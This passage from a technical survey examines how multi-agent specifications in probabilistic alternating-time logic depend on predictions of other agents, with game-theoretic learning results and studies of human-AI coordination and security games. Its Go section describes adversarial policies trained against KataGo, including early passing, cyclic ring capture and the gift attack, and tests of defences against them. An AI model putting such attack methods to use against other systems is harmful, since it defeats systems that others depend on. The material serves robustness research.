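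Two differences limit how far this work applies to pATL. First, the sets surround the other players' equilibrium strategies, which the method computes along with the player's own, whereas a pATL prediction is supplied from outside the method. In a two-player zero-sum game, the robust equilibrium is the same for every radius, so if agent 2 is a jammer, the solution is always a fair coin. The radius mattered in the table above only because the prediction of 0.7 is not equilibrium play. Second, the games with finitely many actions that Lanzetti and colleagues analyse are one-shot, so they have no "eventually" or "always" goals.

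### Robustness to chance

He and Parker's own method covers temporal goals, but it deals with errors in the transition probabilities. In their interval games, each transition probability can lie anywhere between a lower and an upper bound, and a guarantee has to hold for every opponent strategy and all probabilities in these intervals. In a zero-sum game, the method treats the probabilities as if the opponent chose them, which reduces the problem to an ordinary concurrent game. He and Parker implemented the method in PRISM-games and report that checking zero-sum interval games performs comparably to checking ordinary ones.

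This method covers wheels that slip more often than expected, but it includes no prediction about opponents. An engineer could add one by treating the predicted opponents as part of chance. However, the method requires every transition either to be impossible or to have a probability with a lower bound above 0. In the waiting example, it would accept a range of 0.98 to 0.995 for $e$, but not 0.98 to 1. It therefore covers errors in how often transitions occur, but not the most damaging error, a change in which transitions are possible.

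Berthon and colleagues' robust version of PATL requires a formula to remain true when each transition probability shifts by up to ε, which may make transitions appear or disappear. In their example, two companies each either treat their wastewater or discharge it into a shared river. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its water, the quality becomes high or low with probability 1/2 each. Either company alone can therefore ensure high quality in the next step with probability 0.5. With ε = 0.05, this guarantee falls to 0.45, while the two companies together can guarantee 0.95. The opponents are still fully adversarial, so ε bounds errors in the model of the river, not errors in predicting the other company.

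| Method | What may differ from the model | Opponents | Can the support change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon bound | opponents' behaviour, within δ at each step | near a prediction | yes, but the loss grows with the number of steps |
| Chatterjee | transition probabilities | any, or a prediction that is part of chance | no |
| Lanzetti and colleagues | other players' strategies in a one-shot game | near an equilibrium | yes |
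| He and Parker | transition probabilities within intervals | any | no |
| Berthon and colleagues | transition probabilities, within ε or through shared parameters | any | yes |

Berthon and colleagues' definition can also be misread. It requires the formula to be true for each possible set of probabilities, which would let the proponents choose a new strategy for each set. In their proofs, the proponents first choose one strategy, which is then tested against every set.

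The difference can matter if several probabilities depend on a shared parameter. Suppose one radio channel works with probability $0.5+x$ and another with probability $0.5-x$, for some unknown $x$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. For each $x$, one of the channels works with probability at least 0.5, so the definition counts 0.5 as achievable. But an agent that must pick a channel without knowing $x$, and without randomising, can guarantee only 0.4. A deployed system doesn't know the true probabilities, so it needs the order used in the proofs, where one strategy has to work for every possible set of probabilities.

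## What happens when the other agents adapt to the system?

A pATL prediction stays the same whichever strategy the proponents choose. Real agents may watch the system after its release, work out what it does and change their behaviour, which could make the prediction wrong. More data before release would not prevent this error, because the prediction may have been right until the release.

### A jammer or a partner that notices

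In the channel example, agent 2 picks channel 2 with probability 0.7, so agent 1 always uses channel 2. Suppose agent 2 eventually notices this. If agent 2 is a jammer, it will then always pick channel 1, and agent 1's success probability will fall from 0.7 to 0. If it is a partner, it will always pick channel 2, and the probability will rise to 1.

| Agent 1's strategy | Agent 2 as predicted | Jammer that knows the strategy | Partner that knows the strategy |
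|---|---|---|---|
| Always channel 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 with probability 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent 2's adaptation can help or harm agent 1, depending on agent 2's goals, which are not part of the model. The fair coin protects agent 1 from the jammer but also keeps agent 1 from benefiting from the partner's help.

Let $R(\sigma)$ be the opponents' behaviour once they have adapted to the strategy $\sigma$. The deployed system then succeeds with probability $P^{\sigma,R(\sigma)}(\gamma)$, while a pATL checker computes $P^{\sigma,\beta}(\gamma)$ for a fixed predicted behaviour $\beta$. If the opponents always find the most harmful response, the proponents can secure only the worst-case value.

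How quickly the other agents adapt also matters. If a jammer takes ten rounds to notice that the system always uses channel 2, that policy delivers about seven messages in 100 rounds, compared with 50 for the coin. If the mission lasts only ten rounds, always using channel 2 still delivers about seven messages, while the coin delivers five.

A designer could try to model the adaptation by having the state record agent 1's last pick and predicting that the jammer always avoids that channel. Agent 1 can then alternate between the channels. After agent 1 picks channel 2, the jammer goes to channel 1, where agent 1 is now transmitting, so every message after the first gets through and alternation scores 1 under pATL from then on. But a jammer that notices the alternation can stop every message again. The rule for how the jammer adapts is itself a prediction, fixed before agent 1 chooses its strategy.

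### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

The best-known experiments on this problem come from the board game Go. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search looks ahead, using the same network to predict the opponent's replies. This training resembles optimising against a predicted opponent that plays like KataGo, although nobody wrote a pATL specification for the program.

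In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The attackers could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. Training started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

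The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

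The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and got a different adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays much better than any human. At ten million positions per move, the original KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

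The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even though the network used only light search. After further training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

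Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's continued training on cyclic positions. For another, they alternated between training an attacker and training the victim to resist it, for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to find out whether KataGo's convolutional network was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

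| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move by the victim | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
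| After nine rounds of attack and defence | the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack took 6% of its victim's training computation, the last attacker in the series took 26%, and the separately trained one took less than 5%. Defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and more search sometimes stopped it, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows. The victim also quickly learned to beat each known attacker, usually winning more than 95% of games against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation compared with finding one. But they could not produce a defence that carried over to the next attack, even when that attack was a slight variation on the ring.

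A specification that requires a high success rate against copies of a system puts no useful limit on the system's losses to an opponent trained against it. In theory, idealised forms of self-play in a zero-sum game such as Go converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the self-play that produced KataGo did not. Adding each discovered attack to the training games widens the range of predicted opponents, but only to include those already encountered.

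The experiments leave open whether a robust Go program is possible. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a large population of strategies, or updating the victim while attackers are still learning, but they tested neither. All the victims were frozen, and the attackers had unlimited practice games against them. The results also don't show that opponents find such weaknesses by accident, since Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these ones in KataGo's years of public use. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates describe past versions of the program. And because every opponent in Go wants the system to lose, the experiments provide no evidence about agents with other aims.

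### When can learners predict each other?

A frozen system is easy to exploit, so a natural remedy is to let it keep learning about its opponents. But the opponents may be learning about it too. Game theorists have studied this situation in repeated games, in which the same players play the same game repeatedly and see all past actions.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who start with a probability distribution over the others' strategies, update it by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to it. If each player's initial beliefs give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use (a condition game theorists call a grain of truth), the players' predictions of future play become accurate in the long run. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

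A standard argument shows why a grain of truth is enough for prediction. Let $w$ be the initial probability of the true strategy. The player's beliefs then give every history at least $w$ times its true probability. Let $\delta_t$ be the total variation distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the opponent's next action in round $t$. By two standard inequalities of information theory,

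$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta_t^2\Big]\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln\frac1w .$$

For $w=0.001$, the right-hand side is about 3.5, so the expected number of rounds with an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 345, however long the game lasts.

This accuracy covers only the play that occurs. A player can predict its opponent perfectly and still be wrong about how the opponent would respond if the player changed strategy, because it never sees that response. If agent 2 is a jammer, the only equilibrium is for both agents to toss fair coins. Agent 1 then succeeds half the time, which it could have guaranteed without learning.

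The condition is also hard to meet. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) first notes that no beliefs let a player learn to predict every opponent strategy. For any rule that uses past play to predict which of two channels an opponent will pick next, some opponent strategy always picks the channel to which the rule gives the lower probability, so the rule is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. A player therefore has to restrict its beliefs to some set of strategies. Nachbar asks whether such a set can be small enough for players to learn to predict any strategy in it, yet large enough to contain their own best responses.

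One of his examples applies directly to the channels. Agent 1 and a jammer each believe that the other always uses channel 1, always uses channel 2 or tosses a fair coin every round, and they give each possibility some weight. The best response is to watch the other agent and react, which none of the three strategies does. So each agent adopts a strategy that the other has ruled out.

Suppose agent 1 picks channel 1 in the first round and the jammer picks channel 2. Agent 1 then moves to channel 2 permanently. The jammer expects agent 1 to stay on channel 1, so it remains on channel 2, and the message gets through. Having seen agent 1 use both channels, the jammer becomes certain that agent 1 is tossing a coin. It then sees no reason to move, so it can stay on channel 2 forever while every message gets through. If both agents start on the same channel, every later message is lost.

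Adding more strategies does not solve the problem, provided the set stays *neutral*. Nachbar uses this term for sets that don't depend on the payoffs, treat players and actions alike, and include simple variations of the strategies they already contain. His proof runs as follows for a game like the one with the jammer:

1. Take any pure strategy $s$ in agent 1's set. By neutrality, the jammer's set contains a strategy $s'$ that makes the same picks with the channels swapped, so it stops every message that $s$ sends.
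2. If agent 1 can learn to predict every strategy in the jammer's set, it can learn to predict $s'$. It would then depart from $s$, so $s$ was not a best response to its beliefs.
3. If a randomised strategy is a best response, so is every pure strategy that it might produce. Neutrality puts at least one of those in the set, and step 2 excludes it.

So agent 1 either cannot predict everything in the jammer's set or has no best response in its own set. Nachbar proves this for all games without a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative) if the players care little enough about the future. For some games, including this one, the result holds however patient the players are. The theorem shows that cautious beliefs cannot ensure success, though learning may still succeed in practice.

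Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players need to predict only the play that results when everyone optimises. In many games, $s'$ is a bad strategy for the opponent too. For example, a partner would gain nothing by always choosing the other channel. Under Norman's weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many coordination games, but the difficulty remains against a jammer, because $s'$ is the right response for the jammer.

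In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) study a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, and each player learns only its own payoffs. The players optimise perfectly and learn about each other only from past actions. If the changes are small enough, then whatever the players' beliefs and learning rules, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

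The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If agent 1 is certain to pick channel 2, a jammer that predicts well will pick channel 2 as well. But then agent 1, if it also predicts well, would have picked channel 1. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a perfect optimiser randomises only when it expects exactly the same payoff from both actions. Suppose the jammer values stopping a message at 1.03 on channel 2 and at 1 on channel 1. It is indifferent only if it predicts channel 2 with probability exactly 1/2.03, or about 0.4926. Its learning rule can produce only countably many predictions, because there are only countably many possible histories. If the payoff is drawn from a continuous range, the probability that any of these predictions makes the jammer indifferent is 0. Foster and Young extend the argument to patient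 players by showing that good prediction would require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row.

Their proof assumes that agents optimise perfectly. An agent that accepts slightly less than the best payoff can randomise when its options are nearly equal, which removes the contradiction. The theorem is also compatible with regular long-run averages. In games like this one, the frequencies of the players' actions approach the equilibrium under one simple learning rule, in which each player responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. An observer could correctly report that a jammer uses each channel half the time, even though its choice in nearly every round is certain.

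### Beliefs that include other learners

The opposite approach is to look for a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct such a class using a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the device.

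Such questions normally lead to contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random when the two probabilities are equal. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the answers are consistent with the program's behavior. Randomizing in this way also lets each agent reason about opponents who are reasoning about it.

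*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this work. Leike and Taylor, who worked on both papers, now acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new class contains all computable strategies and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, they can still converge to an approximate equilibrium by using Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar oracle for agents whose model of the universe includes themselves.

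This does not contradict Foster and Young. Wyeth and colleagues consider a countable class of games, and a payoff drawn from a continuous range falls outside any given countable set with probability 1. The neutral sets in Nachbar's theorem were meant to exclude coordination, which the shared oracle arguably supplies by selecting one consistent set of mutual beliefs for everyone before play starts.

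For an engineer, the construction mainly shows that mutual prediction is coherent. The strategies are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely, but there is no way to compute how close it has come. Real agents from different developers also have no common oracle. Even where convergence holds, it leads to an equilibrium that may not satisfy the specification.

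### Predictions that stay correct after deployment

A specification needs only a prediction that stays correct once the system relying on it is running, not an agent that can predict everyone. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this problem in machine learning and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which changes the risk.

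In the notation used above, the requirement is

$$\beta^*=R(\sigma^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P^{\sigma^*,\beta^*}(\gamma)\ge p .$$

The system will use the strategy $\sigma^*$, and $\beta^*$ describes the opponents after they have adapted to it. If both conditions hold, the deployed system succeeds with probability at least $p$. This holds even if the prediction is wrong about how opponents would respond to other strategies, because the system doesn't use them. A pATL formula alone cannot express the first condition, because the formula requires only that some strategy does well against a given prediction.

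If the system always plays a best response to its prediction, one can treat finding $\beta^*$ as a fixed-point problem. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces the idea to Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s. Suppose a prediction $\hat y$ between 0 and 1 leads to the outcome $R(\hat y)$, also between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the line $y=\hat y$ somewhere, and a prediction at that point comes true.

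However, best responses are not continuous. Let $q$ be the predicted probability that the jammer (agent 2) uses channel 2. If $q$ is above 1/2, agent 1 always uses channel 2, so an adapting jammer never does. If $q$ is below 1/2, agent 1 always uses channel 1, so the jammer always uses channel 2. The jammer's actual probability of using channel 2 therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at $q=1/2$ and does not equal $q$ on either side. With pure strategies, $q=1/2$ is also wrong, because agent 1 still settles on one channel and the jammer avoids it. The prediction can be correct only if both agents choose their channels by tossing a fair coin, but agent 1 cannot randomize in pATL.

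Updating the prediction after each deployment doesn't help in this case. Starting from $q=0.7$, agent 1 uses channel 2 and the jammer moves to channel 2. The new data give $q=0$, so agent 1 moves to channel 1 and the jammer follows. Each update fits the latest data perfectly, but the messages stop once the jammer reacts. *Performative Prediction* calls a model stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces leaves it unchanged, and retraining never reaches a stable model here.

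With a partner, stable predictions exist, but some lead to poor outcomes. Suppose channel 1 loses 40% of messages even when both agents use it, while channel 2 loses none. If agent 1 predicts that its partner always uses channel 1, its best response is to use channel 1 too, which succeeds with probability 0.6. The partner has no reason to switch, so the prediction stays correct, and a pATL checker correctly reports that no strategy does better against the predicted partner. But if agent 1 switched to channel 2 and stayed there, the partner would follow and every message would get through.

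Such losses can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one, and a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes they help cause, but these predictions may explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Agreement between predictions and outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a system is well designed.

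Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy does not reliably produce a fixed point either. Proper scoring rules are payment schemes that make honest reports optimal when the report does not influence the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues drop that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). For two possible outcomes and bounded influence, they construct rules under which the best report is as close as desired to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible for more than two outcomes, and in their simulations the errors often exceeded 5 to 10 percentage points. A forecaster of an opponent with three or more actions may therefore earn more from an inaccurate report.

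A designer can avoid bad fixed points by choosing the strategy that maximises $P^{\sigma,R(\sigma)}(\gamma)$, which includes the other agents' reaction. In the last channel example, this means committing to channel 2. But the designer has to know $R$ for strategies the system has never used, and records of agent 2's behaviour while agent 1 stayed on channel 1 don't show whether agent 2 would follow agent 1 to channel 2.

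## Is the worst case the right standard when the other agents are not enemies?

In Go, the opponent always wants the system to lose. Many systems will instead meet agents that share their goal or don't care about it, an observation that partly motivated pATL. With such agents, a system can fail to meet a worst-case specification for reasons unrelated to how well it is built.

### Goals that need help

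Suppose agent 2 in the channel example can also switch its radio off. When the radio is off, no message gets through whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1's worst-case value falls from 1/2 to 0. Every design for agent 1 then fails a worst-case specification that requires any positive probability of success, and every design, including a radio that never transmits, passes one that requires only probability 0. The worst-case value can't rank the designs either, because they all score 0, even if one would work with nearly every partner it is likely to meet.

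In most cooperative tasks, another agent can make the task fail by not doing its part. A robot that helps carry a table needs the person at the other end to keep holding it, and no controller can guarantee that.

Maximising the worst-case value can select the wrong strategy even when that value is positive. Without the off switch, agent 1 maximises its worst-case value by tossing a coin, and so loses the help of a partner that would have followed it to channel 2.

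Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to explain why methods from competitive games work badly in cooperative ones. In the first game, the players have opposite interests. The AI player picks the branch where a competent opponent would hold it to 3 points, and it gets 7 when the opponent blunders, because an opponent's mistake can only help a player who prepared for the worst. In the second game, both players receive the same points. The AI player heads for the 8 points that an ideal partner would help it reach, but the partner blunders and both get 1, the lowest score in the game. The second game is therefore also a reason not to assume an ideal partner, since a partner's mistakes hurt a player who counted on perfect play.

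These difficulties arise only for goals that need someone else's help. A designer can still require a kitchen robot never to run into anyone who is standing still, whatever the people around it do.

### Putting the partner in the coalition

A defender of ATL can reply by making the partner a proponent. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ψ is true if agents 1 and 2 have a pair of strategies that brings about ψ. In the channel example they have two such pairs, one in which both use channel 1 and one in which both use channel 2. The off switch no longer matters, because a partner in the coalition doesn't use it.

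But the formula establishes only that a joint plan exists. Suppose different companies build the two radios. Each company checks the formula, finds it true, and installs its half of a winning plan. If one company chose "both use channel 1" and the other chose "both use channel 2", no message ever gets through, even though both verified the formula correctly. If each company picks a plan at random, their choices match with probability $1/2$, or $1/n$ when there are $n$ channels.

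How much a mismatch matters depends on whether the agents can try again. If two agents each pick one of two channels at random on every attempt, they match within five attempts with probability 31/32. When a mismatch is final, as it is for the two robots that break the object in the sliding door, the agents need a convention beforehand.

A designer can test whether a convention is necessary. Let $W_1$ contain every strategy of agent 1 that appears in at least one winning plan, and define $W_2$ in the same way for agent 2. Separately built agents are safe if all combinations work:

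$$\forall s_1\in W_1\ \ \forall s_2\in W_2:\ (s_1,s_2)\ \text{achieves}\ \psi.$$

In the channel example, two of the four combinations fail. If channel 2 is broken, the only winning plan is to use channel 1, so the test succeeds and the agents need no convention. The test still assumes that the other company wants the message to get through and has worked out how. When the test fails, the designer again has to predict what the partner will do.

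### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested how much it helps to predict a partner's behavior. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. Some of the five kitchens were so cramped that the cooks kept bumping into each other, and in one, neither cook could serve a soup alone.

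For each kitchen, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people. They split the recordings in half and trained a neural network on each half to imitate the players. One network served as the prediction, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for a real person in the tests.

They then trained an agent to cook with the first network, treating the network's choices as part of the kitchen's dynamics, as pATL does with a predicted opponent. For comparison, they trained some agents by self-play and others in a small population whose members played with one another.

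The agents trained without human data scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. The agent trained on the prediction did considerably better with the proxy human, but not as well as an agent trained with the proxy human itself. The gap between those two agents measures how much the inaccurate prediction lowered the score.

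Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent with the human model scored higher than both rivals in three of the layouts and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant against self-play (p = 0.01) and against population training (p < 0.01). The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning to work around the self-play agents.

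The failures looked like clashes between different conventions. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

The researchers discarded 41 games, either because the recordings were broken or because participants obstructed the agent instead of cooking, apparently to see what would make it fail. When the uncooperative games are included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = 0.06). A prediction drawn from cooperative games leaves out partners like these.

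The prediction also assumed that people don't learn, and the researchers trained a separate agent for every kitchen. Imitation networks might help only because they expose an agent to more varied situations, whether or not the networks resemble people. The researchers think this is unlikely, since population training should have had a similar effect and did not, but they don't rule it out.

A planning algorithm in the same paper shows how badly a wrong prediction can turn out. It did well when it knew exactly how the proxy human would act, but when it planned with the other network instead, it got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. The researchers had made the networks deterministic to keep the computation manageable, so the prediction gave probability 1 to a single action in each state, and neither cook took a random action that might have broken the loop.

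### Partners the agent has never met

Carroll and colleagues suggested training with many different human models and adapting to the partner during play. Later researchers have tried both, often in the same game.

Varied training partners help only if they vary in the right way. *Fictitious co-play* trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how such an agent fails with a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup. The agent ignores this preference and adds onions, making a mixed soup that nobody ordered. Every partner in its training pool tried to maximise the score, so none preferred tomatoes. In the terms used earlier, the person's behaviour was outside the support of the prediction.

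*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent called CoMeDi with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents whose average score exceeded the 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The margin was narrow, and the result comes from a single kitchen. Of 5,000 situations that CoMeDi met with its human partners, 2,349 matched a single convention with a probability above 50%. In the rest, no convention fit that well, so an agent that had learned one convention thoroughly would often have been guessing.

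*CooT* (2025) uses transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to adapt to a partner based on their interaction so far. In its human study, each participant plays with seven agents in each of three kitchens, which allows a comparison of the agents with the same person. Carroll and colleagues could not make this comparison because each of their participants played with only one agent.

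In pATL's terms, an adaptive agent uses memory against a mixed prediction, as agent 1 does when it switches channels after a failed attempt. A pATL checker limited to memoryless strategies would undervalue such an agent unless the state recorded what its partner had done.

### Human attackers in security games

Relying on predictions of other agents' behavior is easier in cooperative settings, because a surprised partner usually tries to help. Security games are a harder test, since the people being predicted want to do harm, though they don't always choose the most harmful action.

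In these games, a defender has fewer guards than targets and commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker sees these probabilities and picks a target. A prediction must therefore specify how the attacker responds to each possible set of probabilities, as the response function $R(\sigma)$ does for opponents who adapt.

One standard model of this response is *quantal response*, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If $U_t$ is the attacker's expected payoff at target $t$, the attacker picks $t$ with probability

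$$q_t=\frac{e^{\lambda U_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\lambda U_s}}.$$

At λ = 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches perfect optimisation.

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that needs no such model. The defender first computes its payoff γ for the case where the attacker picks its best target. For every other target $j$, MATCH then requires that

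$$\gamma-U^{d}_j\ \le\ \beta\,\big(U^{a}_{best}-U^{a}_j\big),$$

where $U^d$ and $U^a$ are the expected payoffs of the defender and the attacker. An attacker's mistake may cost the defender at most β times what it costs the attacker. If β = 0, MATCH gives the same guarantee as a worst-case strategy, and if β is very large, it trusts the attacker to be perfectly rational.

A small game with one guard and two gates shows the difference between a guarantee against every opponent and a guarantee against a predicted one. The attacker gains 3 at gate A or 1 at gate B if that gate is unguarded, and loses 1 if it meets the guard. The defender gains 1 for catching the attacker, but loses 1 if the attacker gets through gate A and 9 if it gets through gate B.

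| Defender's method | Guard at gate A | Defender's payoff if the attacker picks A | Defender's payoff if the attacker picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfectly rational attacker | 2/3 of the time | 0.33 | −5.67 |
| MATCH with β = 1 | 1/3 | −0.33 | −2.33 |
| Quantal response with λ = 0.76 | about 1/4 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Worst case | 1/6 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

In the first row, both gates are worth the same to the attacker, and the method assumes that the attacker will pick the one the defender prefers. If the attacker picks the other gate, the defender loses 6 points.

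Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the best defence against quantal response in 8,823 games, with 363 people on Mechanical Turk playing as attackers. The participants chose among eight gates protected by three guards, and saw both sides' payoffs and the probability that each gate was guarded. They were paid $1.50, plus or minus $0.15 for each point won or lost in a sample of their games, but never had to pay money back. The researchers excluded anyone who missed an obviously best gate in two check games.

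The researchers used 104 sets of payoffs, where earlier studies had used ten at most. In the 100 new ones, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. The quantal response model described people badly, as their choices differed significantly from its predictions in 83 of the 100. The researchers then fitted λ separately to 15 payoff sets and invited 41 people to play them. MATCH still won 8 and lost none, but all 15 came from the sets it had already won, so this test favoured it.

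A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reached the opposite conclusion with 547 participants and 11,102 games. They kept the noisy choice of quantal response but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what attackers saw on the screen:

$$\hat U_t=-9.85\,x_t+0.37\,R_t+0.15\,P_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the probability of a guard, $R_t$ the attacker's reward and $P_t$ its (negative) penalty. They estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games. The predictions fitted 51% of the 100 payoff sets from the earlier study, against 8% for ordinary quantal response. (Pita and colleagues' own test had put the latter figure at 17%.)

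The table counts the payoff sets in which each side did significantly better:

| Study and attackers | Model-based defence better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pita and colleagues, quantal response | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Pita and colleagues, λ fitted to each payoff set | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, weighted-sum model | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, against an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
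| 27 intelligence experts, same weights | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| 24 targets and 9 guards, same weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 24 targets and 9 guards, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The two papers disagree mainly because they tested different models. In a model based on expected payoff, adding ten percentage points of protection has a larger effect at a gate with high stakes. In the weighted sum, the same addition lowers every gate's attraction equally, by about as much as taking 2.7 points off the reward. Changing λ makes the predicted attacker more or less erratic, but it cannot make protection have the same effect at every gate in the expected-payoff model. So Pita and colleagues showed that a robust method beats a poor model, even one with a carefully fitted parameter, but not that modelling people is unhelpful in general.

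The improved MATCH in the fourth row measures the attacker's losses with the weighted sum and uses the fitted model to choose β. With that information, it came close to the purely model-based defence, so Nguyen and colleagues did not show that robustness is useless. They also selected 22 payoff sets in which the competing methods recommended clearly different defences, while the earlier study by Pita and colleagues included many where the recommendations were similar and a draw was likely.

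The experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, and they played somewhat more rationally than the online workers (λ of 0.91 against 0.77). The model was built without data from such people, and its lead over MATCH shrank but remained. It did better than a defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 payoff sets, significantly so in 19. So even trained analysts were far from the attacker that standard game theory assumes.

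Neither study tested a pure worst-case defence, and both judged the methods by the defender's average payoff. That measure favours methods that predict attackers well, but an agency that fears one catastrophic attack might prefer a different one. The attackers also had only a few dollars at stake and, unlike the Go adversaries, could not train against the defence.

### Assuming that the others are rational

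A designer who has no behavioural data for fitting a model, but knows what the other agents want, can use game theory to replace "every opponent" with "every rational opponent". Bulling, Jamroga and Dix (2008), in *Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play*, build this restriction into ATL. Their logic, ATL with plausibility (ATLP), adds a set of *plausible* joint strategies to the model. An operator restricts chosen agents, for example only the opponents, to their parts of these joint strategies, and the formula must then hold for every plausible continuation. The set can contain all Nash equilibria, all strategies that survive some other test of rationality, or patterns learned from data.

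The result depends heavily on which test the designer picks. In one example, two players each show heads or tails on a coin. If both show heads, both win money. If both show tails, only player 2 wins. If the coins differ, neither player wins.

| Assumption about the players | Plausible joint strategies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in ATL | all four | neither player can guarantee winning |
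| Nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy | heads/heads, heads/tails | player 2 decides whether both win or neither does |
| The same, and both players reason this through | heads/heads | both win |
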